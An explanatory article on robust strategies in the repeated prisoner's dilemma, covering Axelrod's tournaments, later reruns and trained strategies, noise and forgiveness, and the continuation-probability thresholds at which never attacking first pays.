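# Robust strategies in repeated non-zero-sum games: not attacking first, forgiving some attacks, and telling the cases apart

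## What kind of games are these, and what do the three rules say?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several parties do. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always another's loss, as in chess or the division of a fixed sum of money. In a non-zero-sum game, gains and losses need not cancel, so both players can gain or both can lose. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum, describes virtually all dealings between people as mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' aims only partly overlap. It also gives a reason to expect the same of AI agents: developers can profit from agents that are strategic and hard to exploit as well as friendly.

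When the same players meet repeatedly, each can base its actions on what the other did before. The three rules for doing so are to not attack first, to forgive some attacks but not all, and to be clear about which acts are attacks and how you will answer them. Versions of all three appear in the work of the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in the early 1980s invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025), Axelrod credited the winning program's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear.

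### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of this research uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor offers the same terms to two prisoners in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. Both serve a moderate sentence if they both confess, and a short one if they both stay silent. Staying silent is called cooperation. Confessing is called defection, or attack, meaning a move that gains at the other player's expense. The payoffs are labeled T for temptation, R for reward, P for punishment and S for the sucker's payoff.

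| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 3 for each | S = 0 for you, T = 5 for the other |
| You defect | T = 5 for you, S = 0 for the other | P = 1 for each |

The ordering T > R > P > S creates the dilemma. If the other player cooperates, you earn 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you earn 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. You earn more by defecting either way, so two players who reason like this both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing just their own.

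Studies of the repeated game usually also require that 2R > T + S, here 6 > 5. Without this condition, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. With these payoffs, each player averages 2.5 a round by taking turns and 3 by cooperating.

### What repetition changes

Repetition lets a player answer a defection in later rounds, so a player who gains by defecting now can lose more later. In theory, this does not help if everyone knows when the game will end. Both players defect in the last round because no later round remains in which to answer a defection. Knowing that, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument holds even if only an upper limit on the number of rounds is commonly known.

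However, the argument needs strong assumptions about what each player knows of the other's rationality, and real players do not behave as it predicts. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, the pair did not settle into constant defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people play long games of fixed length much as they play games with an uncertain end, except in the final few rounds.

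Theorists usually remove the last round by assuming a continuation probability, written δ: after every round, another follows with chance δ. The expected length of the game is then 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which makes ten rounds at δ = 0.9. Suppose your opponent plays grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until you defect once and then defects for the rest of the game. If you always cooperate, you expect 3/(1 − δ) = 30 points. If you defect throughout, you take 5 points in the first round and 1 in each round after it, and you expect 5 + δ/(1 − δ) = 14. At δ = 0.2, when the game will probably stop after one round, the same sums give 3.75 for cooperating and 5.25 for defecting. Cooperation can therefore be in a player's own interest, but only if the future counts for enough. (δ can also stand for a discount on later payoffs; the mathematics hardly changes.)

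### Writing strategies down

*Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* defines a strategy as a rule that determines whether a player cooperates, given the history of the game. Much of the theory covers only memory-one strategies, which depend on just the previous round. A memory-one strategy consists of an opening move and a probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of that round. The player's own move comes first in the notation, so CD means "I cooperated, you defected".

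| Strategy | Opening move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger (without errors) | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so its entry is 1 wherever the second letter is C.

Grim trigger does not quite fit the scheme. The sequence 1, 0, 0, 0 produces the right play as long as nobody errs, because after the opponent's first defection each of the player's own defections leads to the next. But if both players cooperate by accident during the punishment, the memory-one version resumes cooperation because the last round was CC. True grim trigger keeps defecting, since its move depends on whether the opponent has ever defected. It therefore needs a memory of the whole game, or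 at least a permanent record that the opponent has defected.

The number of possible strategies grows very fast with memory length. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, count the strategies that never randomise: 16 look back one round, 65,536 look back two, and about 1.84 × 10¹⁹ look back three.

### Five rounds by hand

The table below shows two matches. In one, tit for tat plays against always defect. In the other, two tit-for-tat players meet, and the second player defects by mistake in round 2.

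| Round | Tit for tat v. always defect | Points | Tit for tat v. tit for tat, with a mistake | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | D, D | 1, 1 | C, D (mistake) | 0, 5 |
| 3 | D, D | 1, 1 | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 4 | D, D | 1, 1 | C, D | 0, 5 |
| 5 | D, D | 1, 1 | D, C | 5, 0 |
| Total | | 4, 9 | | 13, 13 |

Always defect exploits tit for tat only once. Tit for tat loses the five-round match 4 to 9, and the 5-point gap would be the same after five hundred rounds. Two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes earn 15 points each over five rounds. A single mistake lowers each player's score by 2 points here, and it would lower their scores further the longer they played, because each keeps copying the other's latest defection.

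Game theorists call such errors noise and distinguish two kinds. In a slip, a player makes a move it did not intend. In a misperception, a player makes the move it intended but the other player sees a different one, so their records of the match differ from then on. Either kind sets off the alternating defections in the table, which last until another error breaks them. If two tit-for-tat players are both prone to error, even rarely, their average payoff over a long enough match falls to (R + P + S + T)/4, or 2.25, which is what they would earn by choosing every move with a coin toss.

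### Too many equilibria

If δ is high enough and nobody errs, tit for tat is in equilibrium with itself, and so is grim trigger. This is only a weak reason to choose either of them, because under the folk theorem almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if the players care enough about the future. The pattern only has to give each player an average of more than 1 point a round, which is the lowest score the other player can hold it to in this game.

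The arrangement can be unfair. Suppose Ann cooperates in every round, while Bob cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. If either departs from this schedule, both defect from then on. Ann averages 1.5 points a round and Bob 4. At δ = 0.9, when Bob is due to defect, Ann expects 14.2 points from keeping to the schedule and 10 from breaking it. When he is due to cooperate, she expects 15.8 and 14. So Ann does best to keep to the schedule, and Bob has even less reason to break it.

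Perpetual mutual defection is also an equilibrium. A version of the folk theorem holds even under a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires two strategies to remain best replies to each other from any point the game could reach, including points neither player expected. Tit for tat generally fails this standard, because after a stray defection the injured player would do better to overlook it than to start the exchange in the table above. Equilibrium alone therefore does not pick a strategy, and any case for the three rules must also depend on something else, such as who the other players are, how often they err, or how strategies spread.

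### The three rules in these terms

The rule against attacking first corresponds exactly to what Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, call a nice strategy, one that is never the first to defect. A memory-one strategy is nice if it opens with cooperation and always cooperates after a round in which both players cooperated (CC). Being nice does not determine how a strategy responds to an attack, since always cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger are all nice but respond differently.

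The rule of forgiving some attacks but not all limits how a strategy can respond to a defection. A provocable strategy answers a defection with a defection, unlike always cooperate. A forgiving strategy returns to cooperation after a defection or a period of punishment, unlike grim trigger. Tit for tat is both, because it retaliates at once and stops as soon as the other player cooperates. A player can also forgive before any punishment takes place. Lenient strategies let a first defection pass, and generous tit for tat lets a fixed share of defections go unanswered. How much forgiveness is wise depends heavily on noise. According to Murase and Baek, the central difficulty of such relationships is that a player has to forgive the other's mistakes and punish the other's malice without knowing which is which.

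Clarity covers two abilities. One is judging the other player's acts correctly. This is trivial in a game without errors, because every move is what it appears to be. It is harder in the noisy match above, where the first player's defection in round 3 punishes something the second player never meant to do, and the second player's defection in round 4 replies to that punishment. Whether this reply counts as a new attack depends on how far back one looks.

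The other ability is being readable, so that a partner can work out how the player will respond to its acts. Axelrod's word "clear" covers only this ability. Grim trigger shows why it matters, because a threat of endless punishment can't deter a partner who learns of it only by defecting. A player may have one ability without the other. Tit for tat is easy to read but doesn't try to tell accidents from attacks. A player with an excellent record of who wronged whom might respond by a rule that no partner could follow.

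### Four meanings of "robust"

A strategy may be robust in the sense that it earns a high average score against many different opponents, but that average depends on who the opponents are. Suppose five players each play everyone else for five rounds, without errors. If three play tit for tat and two always defect, each tit-for-tat player totals 38 points and each defector 32, even though tit for tat has not won a single match. If two play tit for tat and three always defect, the totals are 27 and 28, so the defectors lead. No strategy scores highest in every group. Always defect is best against opponents who ignore the past, but it scores less than always cooperate in a long game against opponents who all play grim trigger.

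"Robust" can also mean that a strategy is in equilibrium with itself, so a player who faces it can't gain by playing anything else. Glynatsi and colleagues call a nice strategy that sustains full cooperation in this way a "partner". A partner's opponent maximises its own payoff by cooperating throughout. But equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good score. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, and each earns 1 point a round.

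In evolutionary models, strategies that score well become more common. A robust strategy in these models resists invasion, meaning that a small group of newcomers playing a different strategy does not displace it. It must score well against other successful strategies, including copies of itself, and its score against weak strategies matters less as they die out.

Finally, a strategy may guarantee a minimum payoff against any opponent. The minimum can be absolute, as with always defect, which never earns less than 1 point a round. It can also be relative to the opponent's payoff, as with a rival strategy, which never earns less than its opponent in the long run, though both may earn very little.

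A strategy can have one of these properties without the others. Win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that paid T or R and changes one that paid P or S, came to dominate most runs of an evolutionary simulation that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1993. Yet against always defect it cooperates every other round and averages only 0.5, half of what defecting every round would guarantee. Extortionate strategies, which are rivals built to take the larger share of any gains, secure that guaranteed minimum but do poorly in evolving populations. Murase and Baek found that of the 65,536 memory-two strategies that never randomise, 7,639 keep up full cooperation with a copy of themselves when errors are very rare, and 2,144 never let an opponent come out ahead. Only eight memory-two strategies do both, and no memory-one strategy does.

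## Which strategies win computer tournaments?

A computer tournament measures robustness by a strategy's average score against many different opponents. Entrants submit programs, every program plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other, and the program with the highest average wins, even if it lost most of its matches. Robert Axelrod ran the two best-known tournaments, and much of the three rules' reputation comes from the results. Other researchers have since rerun his second tournament and held far larger ones.

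### Axelrod's first tournament

Axelrod (1984) reports in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that his first tournament drew 14 programs from economists, psychologists, sociologists, political scientists and mathematicians. He added a program that chose its moves at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Two players who always cooperate each score 600 points in such a match, and two who always defect each score 200.

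Tit for tat, the simplest program in the field, won with an average of 504 points a match. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto had submitted it. The top eight entries were all nice, counting programs that waited until the last couple of rounds to defect. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, and the best of the other entries averaged 401. Nice programs did well largely because they earned about 600 points a match when they played one another, and there were enough of them to raise each other's averages.

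Small unprovoked attacks led to low scores. An entry called Joss played tit for tat, except that it defected 10% of the time after the other player had cooperated. Against tit for tat, Joss made its first unprovoked defection in round 6, and the two programs then took turns defecting, as in the five-round example above. In round 25, Joss made another unprovoked defection when it was its turn to cooperate, and both programs defected for the remaining 175 rounds. Joss won the match 241 to 236, but each program earned only about 1.2 points a round.

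The nice programs scored almost the same against each other, so their ranking depended on their scores against the other programs, and largely on two of them. The more important was Downing, which estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after each of its own moves, then chose the moves that would score highest. It cooperated with players who responded to its behaviour and exploited those who did not. Because it initially assumed that its opponents were unresponsive, it defected in the first two rounds. Among the nice programs, only tit for tat and the second-placed entry responded in a way that led Downing to calculate that cooperating would score higher. This is some evidence that it helps to have a strategy opponents can work out, though it comes from a single opponent that was designed to do so.

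The results also favoured forgiveness. Grim trigger, which never forgives, scored lowest of the nice entries. Tit for two tats, which defects only after the other player defects twice in a row, would have won the tournament if anyone had entered it. Axelrod had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample program. A version of Downing with more optimistic opening assumptions would also have won. Axelrod concluded that even expert strategists had been too competitive and not forgiving enough.

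### The second tournament

Axelrod sent his analysis to the entrants and invited new submissions. He received 62 programs from six countries, many of them from computer hobbyists, and the random program made 63. This time the players did not know how long a match would last, so they could not plan a defection for the final round. Under the rules, each round had a 0.346% chance of being the last (δ = 0.99654). In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance and used the same five for every pair. Rapoport entered tit for tat again, and it won again.

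Nice programs still did better in the second tournament, where 14 of the top 15 programs were nice and 14 of the bottom 15 were not. But extra forgiveness no longer helped. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats, and it came 24th. The opponents had changed because everyone had read about the first tournament. Some entrants had concluded that they should be nice and forgiving, and others that they should exploit people who thought so.

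An entry called Tester defects in round 1 to find out whether the opponent will retaliate. If the opponent ever retaliates, Tester cooperates once as an apology and plays tit for tat from then on. Otherwise, it cooperates twice and then defects in every other round. Tester never defects twice in a row against tit for two tats, so tit for two tats never retaliates, and it averages 1.5 points a round over a long match while Tester averages 4. Tit for tat retaliates in round 2, so it and Tester have each earned 5 points after two rounds, and both cooperate for the rest of the match.

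Tester finished only 46th. Programs like it lowered the scores of the most forgiving entries, but they lost more when other entries retaliated than they gained from exploiting the forgiving ones. The best amount of forgiveness differed between the two tournaments, but the results of both supported not attacking first.

Accounts differ on what Axelrod learned from the tournaments. In the book's chapter on them, he calls tit for tat nice, forgiving and retaliatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds clarity to that list. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) says he identified five properties: being nice, provocable, forgiving, non-envious and simple. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) summarizes his advice in four points: to avoid envy, to be nice, to reciprocate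 both cooperation and defection, and not to be too clever.

The tournaments support some of these properties more strongly than others. Niceness separated high from low scorers across the whole field. The argument against envy, the wish to outscore one's opponent, rests on tit for tat, which won both tournaments even though it can never outscore its opponent in a match. Simplicity has the weakest support. Axelrod found that short programs did no better on average than long ones in either tournament, so the main evidence for simplicity is the success of one simple entry, tit for tat.

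### Rerunning the second tournament

The code for the first tournament is lost, but the Fortran code for the 63 programs in the second is still available online. Knight and colleagues made it run on modern computers with as few changes as possible and, in October 2025, published the results of 25,000 reruns. Some of the programs make random choices, so the winner can vary from run to run. Tit for tat, which won when Axelrod ran the tournament, won about 63% of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won about 31%.

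Borufsen's program normally plays much like tit for tat, but it can break out of a run of mutual or alternating defections. Every 25 rounds, it checks how often the opponent has cooperated and switches to defecting if the opponent seems to be playing at random or defects very often.

Most of the other rankings moved by no more than three places. The main exception was the original runner-up, a program by Danny Champion, which fell to 12th. Knight and colleagues found a bug in its code that could have carried information from one match to the next, but they could not determine whether it affected the 1980 result.

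In the reruns, programs cooperated in 75% of rounds on average, and only those near the bottom of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Many entrants had written their programs to resemble tit for tat or to cooperate with it, which helps a strategy that cooperates with anyone who cooperates.

To see how far the result depended on this field, the researchers added newcomers from a modern library of strategies. They tried every possible group of one, two, three or four out of 209 candidates, which made more than 78 million line-ups. Tit for tat won 85% of the line-ups with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. (These shares count different line-ups, so they are not comparable with the 63%, which counts reruns of a single one.)

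This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because 63 of the 67 players came from the original field. Knight and colleagues take the result to show that Axelrod's field was especially favourable to tit for tat. In a blog post about the work, *A new preprint*, Knight calls it a mistake to generalise from that tournament.

A small amount of noise overturned the ranking. When each move had a 1% chance of flipping to its opposite, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, tit for tat dropped to 28th, and the program that had come 47th in the original tournament won. Borufsen's program stayed in the top ten, probably because it could break out of alternating defections. As noted in the paper, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the original entrants, since many of them would have written their programs to handle errors if the rules had mentioned them.

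Tit for tat did better when the researchers added the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin. It came fourth, behind Borufsen's program and two generous strategies. One was generous tit for tat, set to forgive a third of defections. The other, which won, was a generous zero-determinant strategy, a type that fixes a linear relationship between the two players' scores. The field was still cooperative, with an average cooperation rate of 73%.

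The largest test combined Axelrod's original programs with the modern library, for a field of 272. Without noise, Borufsen's program was the best of Axelrod's entries and came 16th, while tit for tat came 57th. A computer had optimised eleven of the top 15 strategies. Some of the old entries did better once noise was added. The best of them came fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%. They seem to have had ways of handling problems that rarely arose in their own tournament.

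### How a computer trains a strategy

Most of the optimised strategies come from Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. They started with general forms whose details a computer could adjust. The simplest is a lookup table that gives a move for each possible recent history. The most successful version is based on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. Each of these six moves can be either cooperate or defect, so the table has 64 entries.

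Another form is the finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed number of internal states. Its current state and the opponent's last move determine its next move and next state. This lets it retain some information about much earlier moves without storing the whole history. A hidden Markov model works similarly but chooses its moves and states at random, with adjustable probabilities. The researchers also used small neural networks, which choose a move based on 17 facts about the match, such as the round number and each player's total defections.

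They trained most of these with an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Start with 40 versions of a strategy that differ in their details.
2. Let each version play many matches against the training opponents and record its average score.
3. Keep the ten best, and fill the other places with altered and recombined copies.
4. Repeat for 500 generations.

A particle swarm algorithm was used to train the tables that contain probabilities instead of fixed moves. It moves a group of candidate settings towards the best ones found so far. The training opponents came from a library of more than 170 strategies, including the classic ones.

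Harper and colleagues ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds a match and no noise. Trained strategies took the top 11 places. The best, a lookup table, averaged 2.96 points a round. Tit for tat won none of the runs. The leading strategies never defected first, even though their training did not reward this for its own sake. They cooperated fully with other strong strategies and quickly retaliated against weak ones.

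The top-scoring strategies won few matches. The best-scoring lookup table beat about 48 of its 175 opponents, while the strategy that always defects beat about 162 but did not come near the top on points. Outscoring an opponent is easy, but it usually destroys the cooperation needed for a high total score.

The difference from tit for tat is easiest to see in one of the simpler trained strategies, which remembers only one round:

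| Strategy | Opening move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained memory-one strategy | C | 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.12 |

The trained strategy never defects first, and it forgives about half of the defections against it. But if it retaliates when its opponent has already gone back to cooperating, it keeps defecting until the opponent retaliates, whereas tit for tat would return to cooperation. It can therefore exploit a player who defects first and then accepts punishment, though it never exploits one who always cooperates. It came tenth of the 176.

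These victories are less general than they look, because the tournament included many of the opponents that the strategies had trained against. Harper and colleagues say that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. Strategies can also be specialised to games without noise. When each move had a 5% chance of flipping, the winner was DBS, a program that people had designed to distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks. Two strategies trained with noise came next, ahead of all those trained without it.

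### 195 strategies in four kinds of tournament

To learn which properties help against many different sets of opponents, Glynatsi and colleagues drew random groups of between 3 and 195 strategies from the same library. Each group played four tournaments. The standard tournament had a fixed number of rounds, between 1 and 200, and no errors. The second type added errors, or noise, the third replaced the fixed length with a constant chance of ending after each round, and the fourth had both noise and a random ending. The 11,400 groups played 45,600 tournaments in total.

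Most of the published conclusions rest on fewer than a third of the tournaments, because the researchers drew the probabilities of noise and of a match ending from the whole range between 0 and 1, then excluded tournaments where either exceeded 10%. The restriction is sensible, since with 50% noise every strategy plays at random and with 100% noise each does the opposite of what its author intended. It also has a large effect on the rankings. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), an earlier draft of the study, ranked strategies across all noise levels, and none of its top 15 strategies for noisy tournaments appear in the later version's top 15.

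Because tournaments had different numbers of strategies, the researchers compared strategies by normalised rank. They numbered the places in each tournament from 0 to N − 1, where N is the number of strategies, and divided each strategy's place by N − 1, so the winner scores 0 and the last-placed strategy scores 1. A strategy that finishes fifth out of 41 gets 4/40, or 0.1, and one that finishes fifth out of five gets 1. Each strategy's overall result is its median normalised rank over all the tournaments of a given type.

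The table below gives the leader for each type and some of the statistics behind the paper's advice. The correlations are between a strategy's normalised rank and how often it cooperated after CC (both players cooperated) and after CD (it cooperated but its opponent defected). A higher rank number is worse, so a positive correlation means that strategies that cooperated more in that situation tended to do worse.

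| Type | Tournaments analysed | Leader and its median rank | Correlation, after CC | Correlation, after CD | Regression coefficient, after CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 11,400 | Trained hidden Markov model, 0.007 | −0.50 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Noisy | 1,150 | DBS, 0 | −0.21 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Random ending | 1,134 | Trained 16-state machine, 0 | −0.34 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Noisy, random ending | 117 | Raider, an evolved state machine, 0.022 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

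A median of 0 means that a strategy won at least half of its tournaments. (The paper states in one place that such strategies won all of them, but a median of 0 does not show that.) No strategy led all four tournament types. The only one in the top 15 for every type was a 16-state machine that Harper and colleagues had trained with 5% noise. Its median ranks ran from 0.008 to 0.048. Training with noise seems to have produced a strategy that did better across the four types than training without it.

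From these results, Glynatsi and colleagues derive five pieces of advice:

- Be nice when there is no noise or when matches are long.
- Be provocable in short matches and generous in noisy ones.
- Be a little envious.
- Be clever.
- Adapt to the environment, including the other strategies in it.

Axelrod's rule of not attacking first still applies, but only in some types of tournament. Continuing to cooperate after mutual cooperation was correlated with a better rank in three of the four tournament types, but not in tournaments with both noise and a random ending.

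The advice on envy and cleverness contradicts Axelrod more directly. Complex trained strategies filled most of the top places in standard tournaments, so cleverness did not hurt them. Being "a little envious" means being willing to take more than at least some opponents do. Strategies that played more like extortioners tended to rank better in all four types of tournament, but outright extortioners did not reach the top, probably because they try to exploit strong opponents as well as weak ones and cannot return to full cooperation with the strong ones.

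The fifth piece of advice is to cooperate about as often as the average entrant, as the winner usually did in most types of tournament. This is hard to follow because a player can't see during a match how often everyone else cooperates. Matching the average may also be more an effect of good play than a cause. A strategy that answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection will end up near the average of its field without aiming for it. Tit for tat matches the average in this way, which Glynatsi and colleagues suggest as an explanation for its early success.

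### Does forgiveness help under noise?

The advice to be generous in noisy tournaments seems to conflict with the table. Strategies that cooperated more after being exploited tended to place worse in all four types of tournament, and the correlation was stronger with noise (0.34) than without it (0.23).

Across all strategies, more forgiveness can correlate with a worse rank even when forgiving some of the time works best. For example, this would happen if strategies that never forgive had a typical rank of 0.4, those that forgive half the time 0.2, and those that always forgive 0.8, where lower is better. The behaviour of the actual winners is consistent with a pattern like this. After being exploited, winners of noisy tournaments tended to cooperate about half the time, and few never cooperated. In standard tournaments and those with a random ending, a distinct group of winners never forgave.

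The simple correlation also doesn't separate forgiveness from other traits. A strategy that cooperates after being exploited often cooperates too readily in general, and frequent cooperators did worse under noise. The last column of the table comes from a regression that holds several other traits constant. In standard tournaments, going from never forgiving to always forgiving is associated with a drop of about 30% of the ranking's length. In noisy tournaments the drop is only about 6%, the smallest of the four.

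So the regression shows that forgiveness lowers a strategy's rank least under noise, but not that more forgiveness improves rank there. The winners' behaviour suggests that a moderately forgiving strategy can still come first. "Generous" in this advice means more forgiving than tit for tat but far less forgiving than always cooperate.

Even this reading needs some caution, because noise can make an unforgiving strategy look slightly forgiving when it cooperates by accident after being exploited. With up to 10% noise, that alone could reduce the number of winners that score zero for forgiveness. The advice to forgive also seems to depend on long matches. In noisy tournaments with random endings, the penalty for forgiveness rose to about 29%, nearly as high as in a standard tournament. That figure comes from only 117 tournaments, but it is plausible, since a player gains less from restoring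 cooperation when the match may soon end.

### The ranking depends on the field

The choice of entrants can strongly affect who wins a tournament, as a team from the University of Southampton showed in 2004. Glynatsi and Knight report that a tournament for the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's work attracted 233 entries and allowed people to submit more than one. (Harper and colleagues list a 2005 tournament with 223 entries, which appears to be the same event.) The Southampton team submitted 60 programs that could recognise one another and then colluded to raise the score of a chosen member. Three of these programs took the top places.

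Programs in such tournaments see only each other's moves, so they can identify a teammate only by its pattern of play. Once two teammates have recognised each other, one can help the other by cooperating while the favoured program defects, which gives the favoured program 5 points a round and the helper none. If a favoured program had 57 such helpers and averaged 2.5 points against its other 175 opponents, it would average 3.1 overall, more than it could earn by cooperating fully with everybody. The helpers score badly, but the team needs only its best programs to win. Critics objected that this broke the spirit of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the prisoners cannot communicate. The tactic also changes the players' goals, since a helper that gives up its own score for a teammate no longer has interests that partly conflict with the teammate's.

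The mix of entrants can decide the ranking even without collusion. In Axelrod's second tournament, a program's scores against only five opponents, including Tester, predicted its overall score almost perfectly. Knight and colleagues found that scores against the same five still explained about 96% of the variation in overall scores in their reruns. A tournament with 63 entrants may therefore contain far fewer than 63 independent tests.

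*New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mathieu and Delahaye, 2017) reports tournaments that included every possible strategy of a given type, to avoid hand-picked fields. Always defect won the first, which consisted of all 32 memory-one rules that never randomise, counting each opening move separately. A complete set contains many rules that nobody would submit, including some that keep cooperating whatever the opponent does, and always defect exploits them. Tit for tat finished 13th when added to a set of 1,024 rules with slightly longer memories. A harsher variant, which plays tit for tat until the opponent defects twice in a row and then defects for good, came first in the same test. This is nearly the opposite of Axelrod's finding that tit for two tats would have won his first tournament, though each result holds for its own field. A complete set avoids the researcher's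 bias in picking opponents, but it gives tit for tat no more weight than a rule that no sensible player would use.

Tournaments also don't let a program abandon its strategy after a string of bad results, although it may adjust to its opponent during a match. An exploiter therefore never runs out of programs to exploit. To see what would happen if programs could abandon failing strategies, Axelrod simulated a series of further tournaments in which the number of copies of each program grew or shrank according to its score. Harrington, the only program in the top 15 that was not nice, had come eighth, and its share of the population rose for about 200 generations. By then the programs it exploited were dying out, and by generation 1,000 it had disappeared as well. Tit for tat was the most common program at that point and was still growing faster than any other. Similarly, always defect won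 the tournament among Mathieu and Delahaye's set of 32 rules but could not survive once successful strategies multiplied. Axelrod's simulation introduced no new programs, so it could not show whether a strategy that nobody had submitted would have displaced tit for tat.

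## When does it pay never to attack first?

A player who attacks a cooperating player gains 2 extra points immediately but may lose more than that later. Whether the attacker gains overall depends on how the victim responds and how likely the match is to continue.

### How much the future has to count

Suppose your opponent plays grim trigger. If you attack, you earn T − R = 2 points more in that round than by cooperating. From then on the opponent always defects, so the best you can do is defect too and earn P = 1 point a round instead of R = 3, a loss of 2 points in every later round.

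The next round takes place with chance δ, the one after it with chance δ², and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ) expected later rounds. The attack gains nothing overall if

(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2.

At δ = 1/2 you can expect exactly one more round, and the 2 points you lose in it cancel the 2 you gained.

Tit for tat lets you make peace. Suppose you attack once and cooperate in the next round. Tit for tat copies your attack in that round, so you earn S = 0 instead of R = 3, and after that you are both cooperating again. You gain 2 points now and lose 3 points in one later round, which takes place with chance δ. The attack gains nothing if

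δ × (R − S) ≥ T − R, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

The usual condition that 2R > T + S keeps this threshold below 1.

Axelrod showed that the best way to attack tit for tat is either in every other round or in every round, so only these two patterns need checking. This is because tit for tat responds only to the other player's last move, so a pattern of attacks that works once will work again. Attacking in every other round beats cooperation when δ is below 2/3. Attacking in every round earns the same against tit for tat as against grim trigger, so it beats cooperation only when δ is below 1/2. When δ is 2/3 or more, nobody can gain by attacking a tit-for-tat player.

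Forgiveness therefore weakens deterrence. At δ = 0.6, grim trigger deters a first attack and tit for tat does not. At δ = 0.9 both deter it, but grim trigger does so by a much larger margin. A player who cooperates throughout expects 30 points. Attacking grim trigger reduces this to 14, while a single attack on tit for tat reduces it only to 29.3.

These thresholds are low, since δ = 2/3 means an expected length of just three rounds. But a relationship can suddenly fall below them when one side looks weak. Axelrod cites Caesar's explanation that Pompey's allies deserted him because they thought his prospects hopeless. He also quotes an account of manufacturers close to bankruptcy, whose best customers start refusing to pay and claim that the goods were faulty or late. The customers no longer expect to need these manufacturers, so they have little reason to keep their goodwill.

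### Starting among defectors

Both thresholds assume an opponent who begins by cooperating. If everybody always defects instead, each player expects 10 points a match at δ = 0.9. A newcomer who plays tit for tat earns nothing in the first round, defects from then on, and expects 9. No strategy would get a lone newcomer more than 10, because no move scores better against constant defection than defecting.

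A group of newcomers can do better. Axelrod, who published a biological version of his theory with the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton in 1981, worked out how often its members would have to meet. Two tit-for-tat players expect 30 points each from a match with one another. If a share p of a newcomer's matches are with other newcomers, its average is 30p + 9(1 − p). The defectors rarely meet a newcomer, so their average stays close to 10. The newcomers do better when

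30p + 9(1 − p) > 10, or p > 1/21.

So they need just under 5% of their matches to be with each other. With these payoffs the general condition is p > (1 − δ)/(3 − δ), which gives one match in five at δ = 0.5. At the δ of Axelrod's second tournament, it gives about one in 580. (His book says that one in a thousand is enough, which is too low by his own method.)

The argument depends on the newcomers meeting each other often enough. If they are rare and everyone meets at random, p is close to zero and they fail. Axelrod's example is a class of business students who learn to reciprocate cooperation and then join firms that deal with one another.

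Clustering doesn't help defectors in the same way. Constant defectors who enter a population of tit-for-tat players average 10 points with each other and 14 with the tit-for-tat players, who average 30 with each other. Axelrod compares this asymmetry to a ratchet, but it does not rule out slower takeovers by other strategies.

### What people do

Suppose you meet a stranger, and each of you will either cooperate until attacked or defect throughout. At δ = 0.9, if the stranger defects throughout, you expect 1 point less from cooperating than from defecting (9 instead of 10). If the stranger cooperates until attacked, you expect 16 points more from cooperating (30 instead of 14). Cooperating therefore gives you the higher expected score if the chance that the stranger will cooperate until attacked is above 1/17, or about 6%.

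Economists call this break-even chance the size of the basin of attraction of always defect. The basin is the range of beliefs for which defecting is the better choice, so cooperation can survive more doubt about the other player when the basin is smaller. With the payoffs used here, its size is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1) when δ is at least 1/2. When δ is below 1/2, defecting is always better and the size is set to 1.

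| δ | Expected rounds | Size of the basin of always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.06 |

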